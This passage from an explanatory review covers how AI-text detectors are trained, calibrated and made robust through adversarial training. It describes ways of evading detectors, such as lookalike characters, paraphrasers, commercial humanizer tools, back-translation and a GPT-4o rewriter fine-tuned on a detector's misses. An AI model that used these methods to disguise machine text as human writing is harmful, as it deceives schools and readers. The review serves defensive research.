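# Adversarial examples and growing training sets as defences for AI-text detectors

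## What is an AI-text detector, and why would it need new training data?

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a given text. Detectors existed before ChatGPT, but few researchers worked on them until its release in late 2022. The usual reasons for wanting one are to identify AI-written student essays, fake news and spam. Many detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing. They work very well on text that resembles those examples but often poorly on other text, so the standard advice is to keep adding examples to the training data.

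### How a trained detector is built

Training a detector starts with two sets of text, one human and one AI-generated. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), a survey of the field, describes how researchers usually build them. They take an existing collection of human texts, such as news stories, give a language model each headline and perhaps the first sentence, and have it write the rest. They prefer human texts from before about 2020, since text known to be human is harder to find after that. The pairing matters because a classifier will pick up any difference between the sets, and authorship should be the only one. An AI text that matches its human counterpart in topic, length and style is called a mirror text.

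*Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) documents each step. The team began with HC3, a public collection of questions answered by both people and ChatGPT, and kept 23,363 pairs of answers on subjects such as finance and medicine. Language models tend to write longer answers than people do, so the classifier could have done well by measuring length. To prevent this, the team matched each human answer with an AI answer within 20% of its word count.

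They then took several pretrained models, including RoBERTa, that had already learned general patterns of English from a large body of text. They gave each model a classification head, a small extra layer with two outputs, one for "human" and one for "AI". Next they fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on a particular set of examples. They passed 36,968 labelled answers through each model in batches of 32, and after each batch an algorithm adjusted the weights of the model and head to bring the outputs closer to the correct labels. The finished detector takes any text and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that a language model wrote it.

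A text's generator is the language model that produced it, and successive versions of one product, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, count as different generators. A training-free detector computes a fixed statistic, such as how predictable each word is to an existing language model, and compares the result with a cut-off, so it needs no labelled examples. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a generator's provider adds to the output, so it can reveal only text from providers that cooperate.

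### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector's score becomes a verdict when someone sets a threshold and flags every text above it as AI-written. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts that the detector wrongly flags, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of AI texts that it catches. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a TPR means little without the FPR at the same threshold.

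The usual solution is to fix the FPR first. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) describes the procedure. The detector scores a set of human calibration texts, and the scores are sorted from low to high. With 1,000 texts and a target of 1%, the threshold is the 990th score, so at most ten of the calibration texts can score above it. The TPR at that threshold is the "TPR at 1% FPR". The target is guaranteed only for the calibration texts, and the FPR on other human texts may be higher or lower.

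*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 detectors at a target false positive rate (FPR) of 5%, using more than six million AI texts from 11 generators. One commercial detector, ZeroGPT, could not get below an FPR of 16.9%. Without calibration, the FPR can be much higher. *Who Writes What* (2025) reports that on the same benchmark, at a naive threshold of 0.5, a RoBERTa detector trained on ChatGPT text flagged 15.8% of human texts, and GLTR, a training-free detector, flagged 99.3%.

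Many papers report AUROC instead, the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human text. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but it can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose 10% of human texts score above every AI text and the other 90% score below every AI text. The AUROC is 0.90, but any threshold that flags only 1% of human texts lies above all the AI texts, so the TPR at 1% FPR is zero.

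What an FPR means in practice depends on how many texts are human. Take 10,000 essays, of which 1,000 are AI-generated, and a detector that catches 95% of those, or 950. At 1% FPR it also flags 90 of the 9,000 human essays, so about one flag in twelve is false. At 5% FPR it flags 450 human essays, and about one flag in three is false. If only 100 of the 10,000 essays were AI-generated, even the 1% setting would produce 99 false flags beside 95 correct ones. (The example holds the TPR at 95% throughout; with a real detector the stricter threshold would also catch fewer AI essays.)

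### Distribution shift

All these figures describe performance on the texts used to measure them. A distribution shift is a difference between the texts a detector was trained on and the texts it must judge. Its four main sources are altered text, new generators, new genres and changes in human writing.

Altered text is AI output that somebody has changed, often to escape detection, by swapping in synonyms, adding misspellings or paraphrasing the whole. When Dugan and colleagues replaced some letters with lookalike characters from other alphabets, the accuracy of Originality, the best commercial detector in their comparison, fell from 85.0% to 9.3% at a nominal 5% false positive rate. But paraphrasing raised the accuracy of a RoBERTa detector trained on output from GPT-2, a 2019 generator, from 56.7% to 72.9%. The team believes the paraphrasing model, which dated from the same period as GPT-2,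 accidentally made the texts more like the detector's training data.

A new generator can cause as large a drop even when nobody is trying to evade detection. In *DetectRL*, Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa on text from one generator at a time and tested it on the others. They reported F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of AI texts caught with the share of flags that are correct. The detector trained on GPT-3.5 was almost perfect on GPT-3.5 but scored 94.7 on Llama-2 and only 62.9 on Claude. The detector trained on Claude still scored 96.8 on GPT-3.5, so the drop depends on which generator is in the training set as well as on which one is missing. A change in generation settings can also cause a drop. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* cites an experiment in which accuracy fell by 21% when the training and test texts came from different methods of picking each next word.

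Newer generators are not always harder to detect. In *LLMTrace* (2025), one detector did better on newer generators, with F1 (here on a scale from 0 to 1) rising by 0.109 per year of release date. This is probably because the older generators in the test were small open models, and the training set contained little of their output. Detection depends on how similar a generator's text is to the training data, and text from a 2022 generator can be less similar than text from a 2025 one.

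A detector's performance can similarly vary with genre, the kind of text. In DetectRL, a detector trained on academic abstracts scored 100 on abstracts, 75.9 on news and 70.7 on reviews. In RAID, a detector called RADAR caught 99.2% of ChatGPT's texts about books but 0.4% of its film reviews, at 5% FPR.

Human writing also varies and changes, which can lead detectors to flag people who wrote their own text. A detector learns what human writing looks like from the people in its training set. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* describes a test in which seven public detectors were almost always right about essays by American eighth-graders but had a false positive rate close to 60% on English-exam essays by Chinese learners. Writing habits also change over time. The human abstracts in DetectRL date from 2002 to 2017, before people could use chatbots to revise their work. When Wu and colleagues ran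 human texts through paraphrasing tools to imitate revision, the average AUROC of four trained detectors fell from 0.994 to 0.870. A threshold calibrated on older human writing can therefore produce a higher false positive rate than the one it was set for, even if the detector hasn't changed.

### Where the recommendation comes from

The usual remedy is to train the detector on adversarially altered text, add output from new generators and text from new genres to the training set as they appear, and fine-tune the detector on a small labelled sample of the kind of text it will judge next.

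Three of the four appear in *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection* by Wu, Yang and colleagues, a review published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2025, and in an earlier version from 2023. Their main evidence on generators is OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, which was nearly perfect on GPT-2 text but had an AUROC of only about 0.75 on text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They report that a few hundred additional examples are enough to adapt a RoBERTa detector to other generators, and conclude that training on text from many generators could make detectors substantially more robust. They also cite studies in which training on adversarial examples improved detection of manipulated text.

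The argument about generators has a gap. Once a detector has trained on a few hundred texts from a generator, that generator is no longer unseen. The detector's success on it supports small-sample adaptation, the fourth part of the advice, but does not show that training on ten generators prepares a detector for an eleventh.

RAID leaves a similar gap. Dugan and colleagues found that RoBERTa detectors trained on GPT-2 reached 95% or more on GPT-2 text in five genres but rarely passed 60% on other generators in the same genres. They called for training sets with many generators, and warned that any such dataset goes out of date. But they tested only existing detectors and trained none on the benchmark, so they showed the failure without testing whether more varied training data would fix it.

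*Detecting AI-Generated Text* gives the clearest advice on genres, which is to train on the target genre if it is known and on a mixture if it is not. The survey also recommends including many human authors who differ in style and language proficiency. As evidence, it cites results such as a 20% fall in accuracy for one trained detector on unfamiliar data, and a study that adapted existing detectors using a small amount of text from a new genre. It describes data collection as a permanent task because detectors trained on text from older generators do not work well on text from newer ones.

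Later papers treat this as regular maintenance. *DACTYL* (2025) compares detection to the long contest between social networks and bots, and argues that a detector's owner should keep looking for weaknesses and retraining. It gives the example of Pangram Labs, a company that searches for texts its detector gets wrong and trains on them. *AI Generated Text Detection* (2026) proposes newer generators, adversarial examples and a regular supply of new cases, but only as future work, and does not test how much any of them would help.

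### Testing on what the detector has not seen

Many papers don't test whether a detector trained on new data also works on text from outside that dataset. They commonly use a random split, which means shuffling one dataset, training on 80% of it and testing on the remaining 20%. Baidya and colleagues did this with HC3, and their fine-tuned detectors reached AUROCs of at least 0.994. But ChatGPT wrote all the AI answers in both portions, to questions from the same sources, so any pattern specific to ChatGPT or to how the dataset was put together is as useful in the test as it was in training. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) points to one such pattern in DetectRL, where some AI documents, mostly from one generator, open with a chat-style introduction. Human texts in that dataset never do, so those documents are easy to detect. A detector could learn that cue and do well on a random split,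 but be no use against a generator that leaves out the introduction.

A random split measures only how well a detector handles text similar to its training data. To measure how it handles anything else, the test must hold out a whole generator, genre or type of attack, so that the training set contains no examples of it. When Baidya and colleagues moved their detectors from HC3 to a second collection, whose AI text came from Mistral-7B, every fine-tuned model performed worse. This test is harder than a random split, but it changes both the generator and the source of the questions, so we can't tell which caused the drop.

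*C-ReD* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, tests detectors on new generators and new genres in separate experiments. The first trains detectors on seven generators and tests them on those seven plus Claude-3.5-Haiku and Gemini-2.5-Flash. The second keeps the generator fixed, trains detectors on one genre and tests them on five.

How well a detector does on a held-out generator also depends on how different that generator is from those in the training set. The survey by Wu and colleagues cites evidence that trained detectors transfer well between larger and smaller models of one family but badly between families. Holding out one model while others from its family stay in the training set is therefore a fairly easy test.

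The cleanest way to ensure that a generator is new to a detector is to use one released after the detector's training data was collected. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) tested two classifiers this way, both built on measured features of the text. One missed 23.25% of texts from GPT-5.2, and the other, trained on a different dataset, missed 3.42%. Because the test set contained no human writing, a detector that flagged every text would have missed nothing. The lower miss rate could therefore mean that the second classifier is better at distinguishing AI text from human writing, or only that it flags text more readily.

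## How does training a detector against an attacker work?

An adversarial example is an AI text that a person or program has altered to make a detector more likely to classify it as human-written. The simplest way to use such texts is adversarial augmentation: making a set of them once, labelling them as AI-written and adding them to the training data. A detector trained this way may do well on that set but still fail on other kinds of alteration. Adversarial training replaces the fixed set with a second program, the attacker, which keeps producing new examples that target the detector's current weaknesses.

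### The training loop

A round of adversarial training usually goes like this:

1. The attacker takes a batch of AI texts and writes an altered version of each.
2. The detector scores the altered versions.
3. An algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights, so that alterations which lowered the detector's score become more likely.
4. The detector trains on human texts, the original AI texts and the altered ones.
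5. The next round starts with the updated attacker and detector.

Suppose the detector gives an AI-written paragraph a 95% probability of being AI-written, but gives the attacker's paraphrase of it only 40%. The attacker's update makes it more likely to produce similar paraphrases. The detector then trains on the paraphrase with the label "AI", and might give the next one like it 80%. Paraphrases of that kind no longer work well, so later updates move the attacker towards other kinds.

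Researchers write the goal of the whole process as a min-max objective. Let $d_\phi(x)$ be the detector's estimate of the probability that text $x$ is AI-written, and let $g_\sigma(m)$ be the attacker's altered version of an AI text $m$. The symbols $\phi$ and $\sigma$ stand for the weights of the detector and the attacker, and $h$ is a human text:

$$\min_{\phi}\,\max_{\sigma}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{h}\big[-\log(1-d_\phi(h))\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{m}\big[-\log d_\phi(m)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{m}\big[-\log d_\phi(g_\sigma(m))\big]$$

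Each logarithm is a penalty for a wrong score. An AI text given a 0.9 probability of being AI-written adds a penalty of about 0.1, and one given a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the training texts, so the formula adds up the average penalties for human texts, original AI texts and altered AI texts. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the AI texts count.

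The attacker can affect only the penalty for altered texts, and its updates raise that penalty, while the detector's updates lower the total penalty. Training aims to find the detector with the lowest total penalty against the attacker that is worst for it.

Training solves this only approximately. The detector and the attacker take turns making small updates, and the attacker can alter text only in the ways its design allows. If the attacker is a paraphrasing model, the "worst" attacker in the formula is only the version of that model whose paraphrases are hardest for the detector to classify.

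### RADAR

In *RADAR*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2023) were apparently the first to train an AI-text detector against a paraphraser. They started with 160,000 human documents from WebText, a collection of web pages. For each document, they gave a language model the first 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had it write a continuation of up to 200 tokens. The paraphraser, which acted as the attacker, was T5-large, a pretrained model that turns one text into another. The detector was RoBERTa-large. They did this separately for eight open language models with roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters, including LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B, training one detector for each.

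Updating the attacker is harder than updating the detector. Training normally relies on calculating how a tiny change in each weight would affect the final error, but the attacker outputs whole words, which can't change by tiny amounts. RADAR therefore uses reinforcement learning, where the attacker's reward for each paraphrase is the detector's estimate of the probability that a human wrote it. The algorithm, a version of proximal policy optimization, makes paraphrases with above-average rewards more likely, limits how much the attacker can change in one update, and adds a small bonus for varied output. The attacker's reward is therefore not exactly the penalty in the formula above, but both push the attacker in the same direction.

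The reward does not depend on whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. Hu and colleagues checked quality afterwards by having GPT-3.5-Turbo rate paraphrases of 100 documents, and the trained attackers scored better than the original T5-large. They set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for the detector's updates because each human text came with two AI texts, the original and its paraphrase. They trained until the detector's AUROC on a separate set of WebText documents stopped improving, and kept the best version.

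They then tested the detectors on news, encyclopedia passages, short stories and English-exam essays by non-native speakers. To see whether RADAR could also handle an attacker it had not been trained against, they had GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase the AI texts. On unaltered AI text, RADAR's average AUROC was 0.856, below the 0.900 of OpenAI's GPT-2 detector and the 0.904 of the best training-free method. On the paraphrased texts, RADAR scored 0.857, while OpenAI's detector fell to 0.627 and no other method scored above 0.651.

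This is good evidence that training against one paraphraser can protect a detector against another. RADAR had an advantage, because each of its detectors had trained on the generator that wrote its test texts. But that probably doesn't explain the gap, since OpenAI's detector was ahead before the paraphrasing. Performance on paraphrased text varied by genre, with an AUROC of 0.955 for news but 0.763 for the exam essays, of which there were only 90.

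RADAR's results on unseen generators were mixed. On unparaphrased LLaMA text, the detector trained on Vicuna reached 95.0% of the AUROC of the detector trained on LLaMA. In the reverse test, the LLaMA detector reached only 68.2% of the Vicuna detector's AUROC. Hu and colleagues found that detectors usually transferred better if they had been trained on generators tuned to follow instructions, such as Vicuna. On GPT-4 text, the best of the eight detectors had an AUROC of 0.915, but only three passed 0.8, and three did no better than OpenAI's detector. The generator stays fixed throughout training, so the attacker supplies new paraphrases of that generator's text but no examples from other generators.

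### Why robustness in one genre need not transfer

Later tests found much larger differences between genres. In RAID, the benchmark described above, RADAR caught nearly all of ChatGPT's texts about books and almost none of its film reviews. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) tested RADAR on seven collections of human-written student essays and an AI mirror text for each essay. They work for Pangram Labs, which sells a rival detector trained partly on a fixed set of rewritten texts.

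At 5% FPR, RADAR caught 3.33% of the AI essays, fewer than the 5% that random flagging would have caught. At its default threshold it caught 70.67%, but it also flagged 51.87% of the human essays. Both results occurred because RADAR gave many human essays very high scores, which raised the threshold for 5% FPR above the scores of nearly all the AI essays. RADAR did better on two sets of altered texts from RAID, which mix genres, catching about 62% of each at 5% FPR.

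The AI essays came from newer generators than the ones in RADAR's training data, which could explain some of the misses. The newer generators can't explain the false flags, because a human essay gets the same score whichever generators are in the test. RADAR falsely flagged human essays because they were unlike the human text in its training data.

This may happen because the penalty for flagging human writing is averaged over the human texts in the training set, which in RADAR's case were web pages. Training never directly corrects a high score on a student essay. Meanwhile, the attacker removes the most obvious differences between AI text and human web pages, so the detector has to rely on subtler ones. Some of these may be habits of people who write for the web. If a fourteen-year-old's essay lacks them, a detector that treats their absence as a sign of AI will flag it. Training on altered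 text is limited in the same way, because the attacker only paraphrases continuations of web pages.

RADAR may also produce false flags because its attacker paraphrases AI texts but never human ones. Every paraphrased text in training is therefore labelled "AI", and the detector could learn to recognise paraphrasing itself. Hu and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase human news stories and counted the results as AI text, and RADAR was good at identifying them. But a student who writes an essay and then has a tool improve the wording might consider an "AI" label a false flag.

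### Learning from examples in a prompt

Koike, Kaneko and Okazaki (2023), in *OUTFOX*, set up a similar contest without changing any model's weights. ChatGPT serves as both detector and attacker, and each side learns from examples in its prompt. The detector's prompt contains ten labelled essays on similar questions: five student essays, two ordinary AI essays and three essays by the attacker. The attacker's prompt contains AI essays with the labels the detector gave them. The attacker then writes a new essay from the essay question, so it isn't limited to paraphrasing an existing text.

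The team built a dataset of 15,400 essay questions, each with an essay by an American student in grades 6 to 12 and an AI essay. They kept 500 of these for testing. Trained without examples from the attacker, the detector caught 94.0% of ordinary ChatGPT essays but only 24.8% of the attacker's. Trained with them, it caught 69.6% of the attacker's essays, and its F1 on the attacked test set rose from 39.4 to 80.7. Its other results worsened slightly, with the FPR rising from 1.2% to 2.8% and F1 on ordinary ChatGPT essays falling from 96.4 to 95.0.

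How well this defence transfers depends on which attacker supplied the examples. Koike and colleagues also tested DIPPER, a separate paraphrasing model. Putting DIPPER's essays in the detector's prompt raised F1 on DIPPER's essays from 79.0 to 87.8 but lowered F1 on the OUTFOX attacker's essays from 39.4 to 34.0. Examples from the OUTFOX attacker helped against both attackers, and raised F1 on DIPPER's essays to 82.9. The team suggests this is because the OUTFOX attacker produces more varied essays than a paraphraser does.

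All the AI essays in the detector's prompt came from ChatGPT, but the team also tested the detector on two other generators. The attacker's examples made almost no difference on ordinary essays from GPT-3.5, where F1 was already 96.8. On essays from FLAN-T5-XXL, an open model from Google, they raised F1 from 80.5 to 83.2. The gain on this unseen generator is modest and comes from only one genre.

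Koike and colleagues ran only one round between the attacker and the detector. The attacker learned from the labels of a detector that had never seen an attacked essay. The F1 of 80.7 was therefore measured against an attacker that had not adapted to the improved detector, and another round might have lowered it.

### Does the attacker need to keep changing?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, compared several kinds of defence on the same data. Their own method, GREATER, updates an attacker and a detector in the same training step, so the attacker's examples start easy and become harder as training goes on. The attacker estimates which words matter most to the detector's verdict and replaces as few of them as possible. It has access only to the detector's output and not its weights, like a customer of a commercial detector.

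The data, from the research competition SemEval, contained AI texts from five generators and human texts from five sources, including Reddit, Wikipedia and arXiv. The detectors trained on 8,000 texts, far more labelled examples than *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) uses for adversarial training. Li and colleagues then tested the detectors on 16 kinds of alteration, most of which GREATER's training had not included. They measured the attack success rate, the share of AI texts that the detector caught before the alteration but took for human writing afterwards.

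The table gives attack success rates in percent for five of the tests. "Edits added" and "paraphrases added" refer to adversarial augmentation, each with a fixed set of one kind of alteration. The RADAR column shows results for a new detector that the team trained with RADAR's method on the SemEval data.

| Alteration in the test | No defence | Edits added | Paraphrases added | RADAR | GREATER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
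| Small edits | 34.7 | 4.6 | 32.3 | 18.8 | 8.9 |
| Paraphrasing | 70.6 | 54.7 | 6.3 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Typing errors | 60.1 | 61.6 | 59.7 | 41.5 | 1.1 |
| Targeted synonym swaps | 72.3 | 70.8 | 70.0 | 14.5 | 6.1 |
| GREATER's own attacker | 96.6 | 87.1 | 84.3 | 71.0 | 46.1 |

Each fixed stock worked well against the alteration it contained and did little against most others. RADAR's method was the best of the five against paraphrasing but much weaker against typing errors. GREATER did well on all the alterations it had not trained on, including paraphrasing, even though its attacker only replaces individual words. But its own attacker still evaded it 46.1% of the time.

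These results favour training against an attacker that adapts, but the kind of alteration a detector trains on seems to matter at least as much. CERT-ED trains on texts with randomly deleted words and has no attacker, yet attacks on it succeeded an average of 15.7% of the time over all the tests, compared with 18.6% for RADAR. Two other methods count as adversarial training but disturb the detector's internal representation of words instead of the text itself. Attacks on them succeeded an average of 42.9% and 48.3% of the time, about the same as the 45.2% with no defence.

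GREATER's average was 5.5%. The paper's abstract reports this as an improvement of 0.67 percentage points over OUTFOX, the best earlier method, but the two averages cover different tests. OUTFOX uses a closed model, so the team could not test it against the six attacks that repeatedly query the detector, which were usually the hardest. On the tests run on both methods, GREATER averaged 1.8% and OUTFOX 6.2%. Among earlier methods with results for every test, CERT-ED was the best, about ten percentage points behind GREATER.

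The benefit also depended on how often the attacker could query the detector during training and on the detector's underlying model. When Li and colleagues allowed more queries, the success rate of paraphrasing fell from 10.8% to 3.5%, but training took longer and needed more computation. GREATER cut the success rate of paraphrasing from 82.0% to 1.7% when the detector was a large version of XLM-RoBERTa, but only from 97.1% to 43.4% when it was a large version of ALBERT, a much smaller model.

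Attack success rates leave out human texts, so these figures can't rule out false flags like those RADAR produced on student essays. The experiment is a good test of unfamiliar alterations, but most of the test texts came from the same SemEval collection as the training texts, so it is not a good test of unfamiliar generators or genres.

### Removing cues to topic and language

If a detector relies on features specific to one topic or language, removing those features during training might help. Two of the methods do this with gradient reversal. They attach a small classifier to the detector and train it to predict, for example, the topic of a text from the detector's internal representation. At the same time, they train the rest of the detector to make this prediction harder. If this works, the representation loses most of its information about topic and keeps what is useful for telling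 human from AI writing.

*AIDER* (Gui, Cui and colleagues, 2025) applied this to topics. The team trained an ALBERT detector first on about 500,000 human and AI texts, then on about 24,000 triplets, each with a human text, an AI text and an altered version of the AI text. GPT-4 Turbo made the alterations, and for a fifth of the texts it altered its own output two or three times. During training, one part of the loss pulled the representations of the two AI texts together and pushed the human text away from them. AIDER resembles RADAR and OUTFOX, but its attacker never learns from its detector, so the method is adversarial augmentation with a large, varied and fixed stock of altered texts.

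AIDER caught 99.9% of the OUTFOX attacker's essays and had an F1 of 92.1, against 80.7 for OUTFOX's own detector. Its accuracy on human essays and its accuracy on AI essays averaged 91.3%, which means it wrongly flagged about 17% of the human essays. Its higher F1 therefore came with about six times as many false flags as OUTFOX, which flagged 2.8%. AIDER had also seen this genre in training, because Gui and colleagues took some of its training material from the OUTFOX dataset.

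On three held-out topics (the environment, the internet and fashion), AIDER's F1 was between 89 and 93, and none of the three other detectors in the comparison scored above 66. Testing AIDER without its topic module gives a better measure of what the module contributes. On the team's own test set, removing the module lowered F1 from 95.3 to 84.1 on ordinary AI text and from 93.4 to 84.6 on altered text. The comparison did not include a version trained without altered texts, so it is unclear how much of AIDER's robustness came from training on them. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design AIDER for unseen generators and that it is vulnerable to them.

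Li, Zhou and Xie (2026), in *Learning from Dictionary*, trained a detector and an attacker together to prepare the detector for languages it had not trained on. The attacker replaces words in AI texts with translations from a dictionary. Since it alters only AI texts, the detector could learn to treat any foreign word as a sign of AI. Gradient reversal is meant to discourage this shortcut by making it hard to tell from the detector's representation of a text whether the text contains foreign words. Across nine languages and eight types of attack, the method raised average F1 by 0.064 and lowered the average attack success rate by 3.8 percentage points compared with the best existing detectors.

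According to an online summary of *Learning From Dictionary* (2026), all the labelled training texts were in English, and the dictionaries covered Arabic, Chinese, German and Russian. Training included no Bulgarian, Indonesian, Italian or Urdu. The gain on these four languages was smaller, with an average F1 of 0.786 against 0.766 for the best other detector, an ordinary fine-tuned multilingual model.

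In GREATER, a stronger attacker made the detector more robust, but here the best results came when the attacker replaced only about 5% of the words. At 25%, accuracy fell from 76.2% to 73.1% and the attack success rate rose from 18.0% to 34.2%, probably because the detector was adapting to texts too garbled to resemble the ones in the test. Stronger attacks also lengthened each training step, from 150 seconds with no replacements to more than two and a half hours with 30% of the words replaced.

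## Does training on rewritten text protect against rewriting the detector has not seen?

In one form of adversarial augmentation, the detector's owner runs texts through existing rewriting software and adds the results to the training set. This works well when the same software produces the test texts. Whether it also works against other software is much less certain, because few studies test on a rewriter that was left out of training. The most direct test found large gains on news articles but a loss on one set of academic texts. Training on rewritten text can also make a detector flag more human writing as AI-generated.

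### Training on the output of commercial tools

Rewriting tools paraphrase AI text, often to avoid detection. Companies sell many of them as "humanizers", mainly to students. For DAMAGE, Masrour and colleagues examined 19 tools, including Grammarly, Quillbot and the paraphrasing model DIPPER, and sorted them into three tiers by how fluent and faithful their output was. Eight tools made the top tier. The seven in the bottom tier often produced typing errors, unfinished sentences or invented citations. When GPT-4o was asked whether the original or rewritten version of a passage was more fluent, it picked the rewritten one 26% of the time for top-tier tools and less than 3% for bottom-tier ones.

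*Humanized but Still True?* (2026) tested 11 commercial rewriting tools and found that each changed or dropped at least one checkable detail in 35–65% of the documents that contained such details.

Masrour and colleagues work for Pangram Labs, which has a commercial interest in showing that rewriting tools can be beaten. They built a baseline detector by fine-tuning Mistral NeMo, a language model with about 12 billion parameters, on human texts from before 2022 and mirror texts from many versions of GPT, Claude, Llama, Mistral and Gemini. They then trained a second detector, DAMAGE, on similar data plus a small amount of rewritten text.

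The team took educational web pages, generated an AI mirror text for each, ran both versions through the eight top-tier tools, and cut the results into chunks of about 300 words. Most tools limit how much text a subscriber can rewrite each month, and the team bought only basic one-month subscriptions, so rewritten text made up just 0.68% of the training data. To compensate, they made each rewritten chunk come up 18 times as often in training. If the 0.68% is the share before this oversampling, rewritten text made up roughly 11% of what the detector trained on.

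### Why rewritten human text keeps the label "human"

Each rewritten text in DAMAGE's training set kept the label of its original, so a human text still counted as human after a tool had reworded it.

If the team had rewritten only AI texts, the detector could have learned to recognise the eight tools, just as RADAR could have learned to recognise paraphrasing. It might then have flagged essays that students wrote themselves and polished with Grammarly. When a tool rewrites both human and AI texts, the patterns it leaves appear under both labels and no longer help the detector tell them apart. The detector has to find differences between human and AI writing that survive the rewriting, and these are more likely to survive rewriting by an unfamiliar tool too.

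*Attacking Only Half the Data* tested RADAR on texts reworded by back-translation, in which software translates a text into another language and back. When only the AI texts were back-translated, RADAR seemed to improve, with its AUROC rising from 0.921 to 0.956. When the human texts were back-translated too, the AUROC fell to 0.554, which is close to guessing. A threshold set to flag 1% of unaltered human texts flagged 37% of back-translated human texts, so RADAR seems to treat rewording itself as a sign of AI.

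Masrour and colleagues also trained a version of DAMAGE without the rewritten human texts. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught slightly fewer rewritten AI essays than the full version (96.83% compared with 98.26%), and it flagged about as many ordinary human essays. The main benefit of including them should appear on human essays that a tool has rewritten, but the paper reports no results for these.

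The labelling is also open to dispute. Masrour and colleagues accept that a human text rewritten by a tool could count as AI-generated. A university that forbids such tools would want its detector to flag the texts that DAMAGE was trained to classify as human.

### How much of the gain comes from the threshold?

Masrour and colleagues tested DAMAGE on the same student essays and mirror texts as RADAR, and also on rewritten versions of the mirror texts. Learners of English wrote three of the seven essay collections. The table compares the baseline, DAMAGE and three of its variants. All figures are percentages, and the default threshold is a score of 0.5.

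| Rewritten text in training | Rewritten AI essays caught at 5% FPR | Rewritten AI essays caught at default threshold | FPR at default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 95.74 | 73.07 | 0.27 |
| Top-tier tools (DAMAGE) | 98.26 | 97.47 | 3.40 |
| All 19 tools | 98.92 | 98.93 | 6.00 |
| Top-tier tools, AI texts only | 96.83 | 95.60 | 3.20 |
| Top-tier tools, whole documents | 96.69 | 95.60 | 3.07 |

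When detectors trained with and without rewritten text are both set to a false positive rate of 5%, the one trained on rewritten text catches 2.5 percentage points more AI text. At the default threshold the difference is 24 points, but the detector trained on rewritten text also wrongly flags 34 human essays per thousand, compared with about 3 for the other.

The difference arises because the baseline already ranked the essays well. It scored many rewritten AI essays below 0.5, but it still scored most of those higher than nearly all the human essays. Lowering the baseline's threshold would have caught them without new training data. Training on rewritten text raised the scores of rewritten AI essays and some human essays, so a threshold of 0.5 became easier to exceed.

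A gain of 2.5 points is still useful, since it cuts the share of rewritten essays missed from 4.26% to 1.74%. But a school might well find an FPR of 5% too high, and the paper gives no comparison at 1%. It also doesn't report how many rewritten essays the baseline would catch at DAMAGE's own FPR of 3.40%, so it is unclear how much the new training data would help a user who needs a strict threshold.

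Baidya and colleagues saw a similar effect when they had a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rewrite 200 ChatGPT answers from each of two collections. After a light rewrite, no detector's AUROC fell, probably because the small model added recognisable patterns. After a second, heavier rewrite, every detector's AUROC was still at least 0.857 on HC3, but the texts' scores had moved towards 0.5, so a fixed threshold missed more of them.

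Adding the output of all 19 tools raised DAMAGE's false positive rate (FPR) to 6.00% and increased detection at 5% FPR by less than a point. This may be because badly garbled text retains little evidence of whether a person or an AI wrote the original, so the detector has to rely on weak cues, some of which also occur in ordinary student essays. The paper doesn't show whether the extra false positives fell mainly on learners of English, whose essays are a large part of the test set.

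### Were any of the test tools new to DAMAGE?

The main results don't establish the paper's claim that DAMAGE is robust even to tools it had not trained on. Only the eight top-tier tools contributed training data. Masrour and colleagues don't name the tools that rewrote the test essays, and they give no separate result for the other eleven. They say they narrowed their experiments to top-tier tools, which suggests that the detector was tested on new essays rewritten by the same eight tools it had trained on.

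They also tested DAMAGE on two sets of altered texts from RAID. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught 93.0% of the paraphrased texts and 97.0% of those with synonym swaps, compared with 91.6% and 96.2% for the baseline. Neither set tested DAMAGE on unseen rewriting, because RAID's paraphrases come from DIPPER, one of the eight tools in DAMAGE's training data, and the team had also added some of RAID's training texts to that data.

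The best evidence on protection against unseen rewriting comes from an attack that the team built against their own detector, DAMAGE. They split their essays into two pools and searched the first for rewritten AI essays that DAMAGE had mistaken for human writing. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on these essays, each paired with its original AI version, to imitate the rewriting tools at their most successful. When the fine-tuned model rewrote 2,000 AI essays based on the second pool, DAMAGE caught 93.2% of them at its default threshold and all of them at a 5% false positive rate.

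This rewriter was new, but not very different from what DAMAGE had trained on. It learned from the output of top-tier tools, and DAMAGE's training set included text generated by GPT-4o. At 5% FPR, DAMAGE caught its output more often than that of the ordinary tools. The rewriter was also trained on DAMAGE's mistakes only once, whereas a determined attacker could repeat the process many times.

### A test with a rewriter left out of training

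Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, kept one rewriter out of training. Their detector sorts texts into four classes: human-written, lightly polished by AI, restructured by AI from a human draft, and fully AI-generated. The human texts were 600 BBC news articles, 599 five-sentence stories and 204 introductions to computer science papers. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 produced the texts in the three AI classes, and a separate detector was trained for each combination of genre and generator. The researchers then used DIPPER to paraphrase the texts in the AI classes once or twice, and gave each paraphrase the class of its original.

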